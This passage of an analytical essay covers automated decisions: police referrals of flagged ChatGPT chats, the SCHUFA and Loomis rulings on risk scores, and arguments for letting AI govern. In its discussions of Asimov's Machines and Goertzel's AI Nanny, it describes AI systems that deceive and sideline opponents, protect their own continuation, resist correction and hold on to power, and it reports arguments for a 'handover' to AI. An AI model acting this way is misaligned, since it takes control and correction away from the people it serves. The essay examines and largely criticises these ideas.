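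Nobody could send the police to a million homes to stop 99 attacks, so a company needs people to review the flags and a high threshold for referring anyone. Suppose that reviewers read all the flagged conversations and keep 90 per cent of the real planners but only 1 per cent of the others, and that investigators then achieve the same rates with the remaining cases.

| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence |
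|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged by software | 99 | about 1,000,000 |
| Kept by reviewers | 89 | about 10,000 |
| Referred to the police | 80 | about 100 |

This is a big improvement, since nearly half of the people the company reports are now real threats. A person can recognize a film script, a history essay or a bad joke, and most false alarms are probably of this sort. A large company can also afford the work. At ten minutes per flag, the first review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people.

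In practice it may go less smoothly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. The table also assumes that investigators catch 99 per cent of the mistakes that get past the reviewers. But if both groups read the same words, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and convincing fiction could fool them both. A further check helps most when it brings new information, such as whether the person has threatened anyone before. The police often have such information and the company usually doesn't, which is a good reason to treat a referral as a request to look into someone rather than a finding that the person is dangerous.

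Human reviewers can't catch an attacker whom the software never flagged, or one who never mentioned their plans to a chatbot. They also can't restore the privacy of a user whose diary entry was flagged, because they have to read the entry to decide that it's harmless.

Reviewing cases also doesn't settle how much suspicion should be enough to report someone. If the company told its staff after a tragedy to be less strict about which cases they keep, reviewers and investigators might each keep 95 per cent of the real planners and 3 per cent of the others. The company would then report 89 real planners to the police instead of 80, but the number of innocent people it reports would rise from about 100 to about 900. Somebody who had lost a child in an attack by one of those nine extra planners would readily accept the change, while somebody who had spent 54 days in custody over a story they were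 writing might just as readily reject it.

Tumbler Ridge was a failure at this last stage. The software found the account and people read it, so a more accurate detector or a bigger review team would not obviously have changed the outcome. OpenAI did not report the account at the time because it fell below the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI says its new threshold would catch this account, but such a threshold is easy to choose after the event. To judge whether the old one was unreasonable, we would need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anybody. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all. If there were 50,000, the decision looks more defensible, although the staff who wanted to call the police about this account presumably did not think it was as common as that.

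Even good records of what happens after a referral won't fully settle the matter. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or they may have frightened a person who was only venting. In the dam example, too, a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm.

OpenAI could still publish much more than it has. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. The most useful figures would be how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those staff reported, and how often police found evidence of a real plan.

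## The SCHUFA ruling: when a court counts an answer as a decision

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits blame OpenAI for withholding information, whereas a German woman objected to information that SCHUFA had passed on. SCHUFA is a private credit agency that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After it supplied negative information about her, a lender refused her a loan. She asked the agency what data it held and told it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

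The builder of an oracle could make much the same argument. SCHUFA had answered a question, and the lender could have granted the loan anyway. The woman, known in the court papers as OQ, complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in 2018 and lost. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether the score itself could count as a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruled that it does if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

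### How a score becomes a decision

The case centered on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The court split this into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person must be serious enough. The regulation never defines "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The second condition was easy to meet because a computer produces the score. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

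On this reasoning, the companies aren't helped even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The court treated the decision as made at the moment of scoring, when no human was involved, so an officer who simply follows the score can't turn it into a human decision afterwards. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage algorithm, which officially only recommends, would probably meet the test if the loan officers always followed it.

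The judges also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe applicants the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe them one but generally couldn't give it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The court's test is awkward for anyone who builds an oracle because it depends on somebody else's behaviour. SCHUFA might send the same score to two banks, one of which refuses everybody below a cut-off while the other reads the score alongside pay slips and an interview. The score is then a decision at the first bank but may be only information at the second, even though SCHUFA did the same thing for both and may not know how each bank uses the score.

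### What the applicant, the agency and the bank have to do

OQ gained a stronger claim to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in her score. If one of the law's exceptions permits the scoring, the safeguards include the right to have a person review the case, to give her side and to contest the result. She did not gain a right to the loan. A SCHUFA employee who agrees that a score is wrong can correct it, but only the bank can grant the loan.

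An agency's scoring that meets the test is illegal unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Germany has a law on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it qualified, because it regulates how companies use a score and not how an agency produces one. According to the National Law Review, the EU court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

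The bank still has duties too. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* describes the obligation to comply with Article 22 as falling on the agency "rather than just on the lender". A bank could take its loans outside the test by giving the score less weight, but its staff would then have to spend time on files that a computer now settles in a moment. It would be much easier for the bank to say it gives the score less weight without changing how it decides.

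### A sentence in Wisconsin

An American court faced a similar question seven years earlier. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to a charge over a stolen car. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with a group of similar people, much as SCHUFA predicts repayment. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

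The report also included a warning that the scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The judge mentioned the scores along with other factors when ruling out probation. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* describes how Loomis got six years and argued that the score had violated his right to due process. The program was proprietary, so he couldn't challenge its validity, and it took his gender into account.

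The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), judges may consult COMPAS but may not use it to determine a sentence's severity, and they should explain that it is only one of many factors. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it.

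The Wisconsin court restricted the judges who use the score, whereas the EU court restricted the company that supplies it. The Wisconsin ruling limited how much weight a judge may give the score, but it did not let Loomis examine the formula. OQ gained a claim to an explanation of the formula, though no say in how much weight a bank gives the result. The GDPR would not have covered Loomis's case even in Europe, since a separate EU directive governs the use of personal data in criminal justice. Still, both courts had to decide when a score determines a decision rather than informing it, and both answers depend on how much the score influences whoever uses it.

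### How could anyone check?

Neither ruling rests on a count of how often officials overrule a score. The Wiesbaden finding comes closest, but it covers only low scores and gives no percentage. It is also weaker evidence of reliance on scores than it sounds, because a bank that never saw the scores might still refuse nearly all the same applicants for their bad finances.

A regulator with access to a bank's records could do better by comparing people just above and just below a suspected cut-off. Here is an invented example with a cut-off of 500.

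| Applicant's score | Refusals at bank A | Refusals at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 495–499 | 95% | 52% |
| 500–504 | 15% | 48% |

Applicants who score 498 and 502 are nearly alike, so their finances can't explain why bank A refuses almost all of one group and few of the other. Bank A is therefore drawing strongly on the score. Bank B may be weighing the score alongside other information, or relying heavily on the score without using a cut-off.

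An auditor could find out by hiding the score from loan officers in a random tenth of applications. If the officers refused 96 per cent of low-scoring applicants when they saw the score and 60 per cent when they didn't, seeing it would have raised the refusal rate by 36 percentage points. If they refused 94 per cent without seeing it, they would mostly be reacting to the same unpaid debts that lowered the score.

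The applicant can't run either test. SCHUFA's legal duties depend on the result, but it can't run the tests either unless its contracts require the banks to hand over their records.

Wisconsin's condition is harder to check because it concerns one judge's sentence in one case. Suppose the score led a judge to give six years instead of four. The ruling forbids this, but the judge could give the same written reasons as a colleague who would have chosen six years without the score, and might sincerely believe them. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* quotes Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, who said that a high score will, other things being equal, make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison. The article expresses doubt that judges can follow the court's instructions.

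One remedy would be for judges to write down a provisional sentence before they open the risk score, so that any later change is on record. A judge who knew a score was coming might put less thought into the provisional sentence, but the record would still be better evidence of the score's influence than an assurance that it was one factor among many.

### The law since 2023

The Court of Justice of the EU took up the secrecy of scoring formulas in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check, as heise online's *ECJ* recounts. The court ruled that she was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data the system had used and how. If a company believes this would expose a trade secret, it must give the material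 to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*.

SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse to explain a score by calling its weights a trade secret. From the explanation, an applicant may learn that the agency has confused her with somebody else or counted a debt she has paid. She will not learn whether the bank would have refused her without the score.

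The reach of Article 22 is still in dispute. Westphal (2025) reported in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU top court review* that an Austrian case would require the court to consider how far the article applies to online retailers that use automated risk scores.

The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have turned the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions for making them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality.

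The member states objected. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the existing prohibition and its limited exceptions but makes the exception for contracts easier to use. A company would not have to show that only an automated decision would work, so a bank could treat automation as necessary for a loan even if a person could have handled the application. Scores like SCHUFA's could still count as decisions under this wording, but more automated decisions might be legal.

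The Council agreed on its negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could start once the European Parliament had settled its own position. The original Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a change.

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that the person who reads the answer can reject it. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The Act mentions this bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, which is how SCHUFA described its own work.

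These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Under amendments the Council adopted in June, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A bank's credit-scoring software would normally fall under the earlier date.

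Knowing about automation bias may do little to reduce it, because a loan officer has good reasons to follow the score. If she approves a low-scoring applicant who then defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the warning. But nobody will find out if she refuses someone who would have repaid, so she gets no feedback on such mistakes, unlike the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. A bank could provide some feedback by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

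### Would a chatbot's advice count?

Most chatbot advice probably wouldn't count as a decision under Article 22. OQ's case involved an agency, a bank and a person the bank was assessing. Somebody who asks ChatGPT whether to leave his job both uses the answer and is affected by it. Even if he resigns that afternoon without thinking further, the law would almost certainly treat the decision as his own. Article 22 can protect people when a bank defers to a machine's judgment of them, but it offers little protection to someone who follows a machine's advice about his own life.

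The situation is different if the user asks about somebody else. Suppose a landlord pastes tenants' applications into a chatbot, asks which ones to reject and follows every answer. He would find it hard to argue that he had made the decisions himself. A computer produces the output, which evaluates an identifiable person and can lead to that person being refused a home. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the SCHUFA ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, just as they use credit scores.

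The chatbot's developer has a better defence than SCHUFA had. GDPR duties fall mainly on whoever decides why and how to use personal data, here the landlord. SCHUFA produces scores for lenders and knows how they will use them, while the developer of a general chatbot may not know that this landlord is screening tenants. But a company that sold the same model as a tenant-screening service would be in nearly the same position as SCHUFA.

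## The case for letting the machine decide

European law gives people some protection from decisions a machine makes alone. But if the machine decides better than the official who would replace it, that protection could leave people worse off. By the same reasoning, a machine that looked after everybody might do more good than one that waited for questions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, argues for such machines in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed building one. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand their decisions to AI.

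### Advice that allows for disobedience

In Asimov's story, four supercomputers called the Machines, one for each region, plan the world's economy. They work out how much steel to make and where to build factories, and people carry out the plans voluntarily. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, says they do so because it is the wisest course and they know it. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines are robots, so Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction.

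Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. An iodine plant in Asia fails because the Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city and never warned the manager, Rama Vrasayana. Engineers can't check the Machines for faults because they used each generation of electronic brain to design the next, ten times over. When Byerley has someone ask a Machine about the steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

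Byerley finds that several people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society and make everyone in a senior post swear that they don't belong to it.

Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience can't defeat the Machines, because they use each act of disobedience as data for the next answer. Suppose the world needs 100 tons of steel from a director who always makes 10 per cent more than the Machine recommends. The Machine recommends 91 tons, and the director makes 100, believing he has defied it.

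So the failures must have another cause, and Calvin thinks the Machines arranged them by giving their opponents bad advice. In her view, the Machines protect humanity by protecting themselves, because their destruction would throw the economy into chaos. Vrasayana now has a lesser job at the rival plant, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, resigned after a cave-in that the Machine attributed to his mistake. He insisted that he had followed its figures exactly and that they had been different the first time.

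The Machines choose each answer by predicting what people will do after reading it, including people who intend to ignore it. So although the Machines look like oracles, being free to refuse their advice doesn't protect people from being directed by them, because they can predict the refusal. If Calvin and Villafranca are both right, the Machine also gave Villafranca a false answer and later denied giving it.

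### Calvin's defence, premise by premise

Byerley calls this horrible. Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" Her case for leaving the Machines in charge depends on five claims:

1. The Machines know what is good for humanity better than people do, and they pursue it.
2. Humanity never controlled its own future, so it has lost nothing.
3. The Machines do no more harm to individuals than they have to.
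4. Losing the Machines would harm humanity more than keeping them.
5. People are happier not knowing that the Machines are in charge.

The Machines' economic record supports the claim that they know best, since waste is below a tenth of a per cent of turnover even in the troubled East. But anyone can check whether people have enough to eat, and Calvin wants to trust the Machines on matters that nobody can check. She says the best future might be a farming society with fewer people, a caste system or anarchy, and that only the Machines know which. If they led humanity into a caste system, she would have to take it as a sign of their wisdom, as she does with the surplus steel, so she could not tell a broken Machine from a working one. Early in the story, she points out that a fault in one Machine would spread to the other three, which rely on its results. When Byerley asks how they can take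 the chance that she is right, she says only that they must.

Calvin is partly right that humanity never controlled its future, which she says depended on the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood. But people could learn to overcome some of these forces, and in the story they have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito. The Machines take away a kind of control that people never lost to the weather, because they can identify their opponents and arrange for them to lose their jobs. Calvin warns Byerley that if he moves against the Society, he will find himself "hampered at every turn".

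Calvin is more convincing when she says that the Machines do little harm. Byerley is a decent man and an elected leader, yet he plans to ban the Society and purge its members from responsible jobs, while the Machines leave their opponents with paid work. On the other hand, Byerley would have to get his law through Congress, where the Society could argue against it. The Machines' victims get no hearing, because they don't know they have been punished. Nobody died in the cave-in, but it was a strange risk for a machine to take if it was trying to minimise harm.

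Losing the Machines might well be a disaster, but only because the world has come to depend on them. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, thinks his people could manage without them, though perhaps not as well or as quickly. Noreen argues much the same in *The Life and Times of Multivac*. The Machines could also protect humanity against losing them by teaching people to run the economy, an option Calvin doesn't consider.

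Calvin's case would be stronger without the claim that people are happier not knowing. People who would object to the arrangement if they learned of it have not agreed to it, and secrecy also prevents them from noticing when a Machine goes wrong. The rest of her argument is still serious, because the Machines have ended war and hunger, and she is comparing them with human governments, none of which managed either. Deseret News, retelling the story in March 2026, notes that Asimov stops there and leaves readers to decide whether the result is horrible or wonderful.

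### A nanny for two hundred years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel argued for a powerful AI that would keep order on Earth for a limited time. He developed the idea in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people and changes the world faster than they can follow.

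He worried that humanity would reach this point before it knew how to make the result good. He also thought that technology was letting people do more damage with less money, education and intelligence, and imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists. In his view, governments were too slow to watch everyone who might do this, and other countries would overtake any country that gave up dangerous research. So he proposed delaying the Singularity while people worked out what they wanted.

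Later events support some of Goertzel's argument. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes AI systems finding serious flaws in the internet's core infrastructure that same month, as part of an effort to repair them. Goertzel expected people to become less and less able to keep up with such threats. AI can also help people keep up without governing them, although nobody knows whether defence will continue to match attack.

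Goertzel's Nanny would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes, a margin he considered modest. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots, along with factories, building systems and self-driving cars. Its tasks would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stopping any technology that threatened its work. He proposed several limits on its use of this power.

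| Limit built into the Nanny | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|
| It strongly resists changing its goals | It may also resist people who want to correct them |
| It avoids actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance | The Nanny predicts what the majority would think, and minorities get no protection |
| It listens to thoughtful people who say it has misread its goals | The Nanny decides whether they are right |
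| It gives up control within 200 years | It hands control to a more intelligent AI |

Asimov's Machines might well have satisfied the majority rule, since most people in the story would probably not have minded a few hostile industrialists losing influence. The last limit fits the nanny metaphor badly. Goertzel chose the word because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves, but under this limit a more intelligent guardian takes over. Goertzel hoped that by then people would have worked out what kind of guardian they wanted.

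### Would it be safe, and would it leave?

Critics asked who could be trusted to build the Nanny, since its developers might secretly program it to obey them. Goertzel replied that people who suspected this would probably capture the developers and torture them until they gave up the password. That threat would deter the developers only until the Nanny was running, because it could then protect them. His better answer was to develop it through an open, international and democratic process. But he admitted that either the world's most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did, or somebody would have to install the Nanny without asking anyone.

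Others doubted that the Nanny would ever give up power. Goertzel thought they were treating it too much like a person. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine designed to keep its goals would have no reason to become greedy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to systems that compete with equals, and the Nanny would have no equals.

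However, the Nanny could stay in power without being greedy. It has orders to stop technologies that threaten its work, most obviously any AI more intelligent than itself. When the 200 years are up, it might honestly judge that none of the candidates to succeed it is safe. Goertzel suggested that if people had not solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In his 2012 paper, he also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

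The technical objection is that a safe Nanny may be no easier to build than the superintelligence it is meant to postpone. According to the summary of their paper in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI (AI whose goals are reliably good for people). Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Althaus's *Ben Goertzel; Does Humanity Need an "AI-Nanny"?* (2011), wrote that a Nanny seemed even harder, because its designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to get one particular wish right.

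Goertzel found this implausible because a superintelligence has to keep its goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, whereas the Nanny would hardly rewrite itself. That removes one problem, but the designers would still have to say precisely what they wanted. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution" and relied on the Nanny's openness to correction, though he conceded that it might misread the instruction to be open.

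He also assumed that engineers would build AI with explicit goals that they could write and inspect. He thought that turning an AI into a Nanny could be much harder if its designers only weakly understood how it represented the world. Companies now train neural networks that fit this description, so his critics' case on this point has grown stronger since 2011.

### The quarrel over handing over

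Goertzel thought of his Nanny as a temporary evil, but some people in AI now expect, or even hope for, a permanent transfer of power. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) uses "handoverism" to mean the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose that direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right goals. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in his October lecture that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. He said people shared it because they thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good, and he urged his audience to reject it.

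*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think it would be safe for people to let superintelligent AI take charge, and that in many cases they should. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew about the company's internal discussions. The employees' argument resembles Calvin's. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases, preventing disasters and stopping people from harming themselves, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars are statistically safer.

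Leaders of rival companies had already objected to such ideas. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He had also said that asking people to give up all control and voice in return for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports.

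Mills linked the employees' view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a New York Times interview in February, he had said that people would really want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Mills also reported that Amodei had said there were many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

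Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

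Amodei called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but his view on letting it complete a task was "mixed", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, and said it would save many lives. But he would consider limits on using AI to build the next generation of AI, and thought companies might have to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to losing jobs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), adds that he wanted society, governments, companies and individuals to share in these decisions.

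Axios stood by its report. Its account of the employees and Amodei's account of himself could both be true, since he can disagree with people who work for him. His February remark also fits his distinction, because driving a car is a task. The essay about the economy is harder to reconcile with that distinction, although he offered the idea as one possibility and said the AI's choices could derive from human values. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

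Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without "actually doing anything different in their products". Anthropic offers agents, as OpenAI and Meta do. By Amodei's own distinction, these products carry out tasks, so a company can sell an assistant that buys groceries and still oppose government by AI.

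His distinction is useful for a car, where the passenger chooses the destination and can take the wheel for the next trip, but less useful when tasks add up. A city might let an AI time its traffic lights, then set the road tolls, then decide which streets to close. Together, these tasks determine who can afford to get to work. In Asimov's story, nobody asks the Machines to govern. They plan steel and iodine, and Byerley stays in office, but by Calvin's account they are still choosing humanity's future. Amodei's limits suggest he sees the difficulty. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but The Straits Times notes that he did not say where to draw the line. According to Anthropic's share-offering documents, Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

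### Is self-government worth a worse result?

Calvin values self-government only for its results, so she gives it up as soon as something else produces better ones. Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice self-government "at the altar of efficiency or security". Goertzel thinks it matters, but not more than survival. He describes himself as a nonconformist who hates bosses. He agrees with critics that his Nanny is odious, and says government is odious too but apparently necessary.

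It is hard to hold that an AI should never govern people. Democracies give up some freedoms in wars and epidemics, and people have to survive to govern themselves. Teslo describes a man at one of the big AI companies who does not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but thinks that would be "much better" than everyone dying, which is what he fears most. If those were the only two possibilities, many people who care about self-government would agree with him.

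Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone can stop or slow the development of superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know how unwelcome a handover would be but have nothing better to offer. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Goertzel started from the premise that nobody can halt technology. Someone who thinks governments could stop or slow superintelligent AI can share Goertzel's fear of extinction and still reject his Nanny.

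Even people who care only about results should ask whether they could dismiss the machine. Say that handing over control brings a gain G if it turns out well and a loss L if it turns out badly, and that p is the probability that it turns out well. On average, the handover is worthwhile only if

p > L / (G + L)

If people could remove a bad machine and repair the damage, the possible loss L might be about as large as the possible gain G, and the probability p of a good outcome would only have to be above one half to justify the handover. If they could never remove it, L might be a hundred times G, and p would have to be above 99 per cent. These sizes are invented, but they show why the self-driving car is a poor guide, since a city that regrets its driverless taxis can go back to drivers. Somebody who values self-government for its own sake might refuse the handover even if it were certain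 to go well.

### Consent that nobody can take back

Asimov's Machines never ask for consent, and they would work against anyone who tried to withdraw it. Alexander would have people satisfy themselves about an AI once and then let it decide. Goertzel's cooperative route would also begin with an agreement, but one that lasted 200 years, or about eight generations. He imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it would be too late to undo the mistake, and he replied only "Oops."

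People sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. But he bound only himself, and only for that stretch of water. Seven of Goertzel's eight generations would live under an arrangement they had no part in making. A constitution also binds people who were not alive to vote for it, but it usually contains a procedure for changing it. Goertzel's comparison of his Nanny with government fails for a similar reason, because voters can remove a government at the next election.

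A right to withdraw consent is of little use if people have forgotten how to manage alone. In Asimov's story, the Machines cannot replace the cotton industry's buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and listening to it crackle. The buyers can't explain how they do it. If a machine took over the grading, the skill would be lost once the last buyers were gone, with no manual to relearn it from. People may also lose the habit of disagreeing. The people solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study seldom overruled a chatbot's faulty answers, even though they had grown up without chatbots.

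The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build a machine that can replace human labour, and that Amodei and his competitors have already made that decision without the public's consent. Amodei told CBS in September that he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, and that setting it up would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If Amodei is right about both, people could have the machine before they have any agreed way to accept it, refuse it or change their minds.
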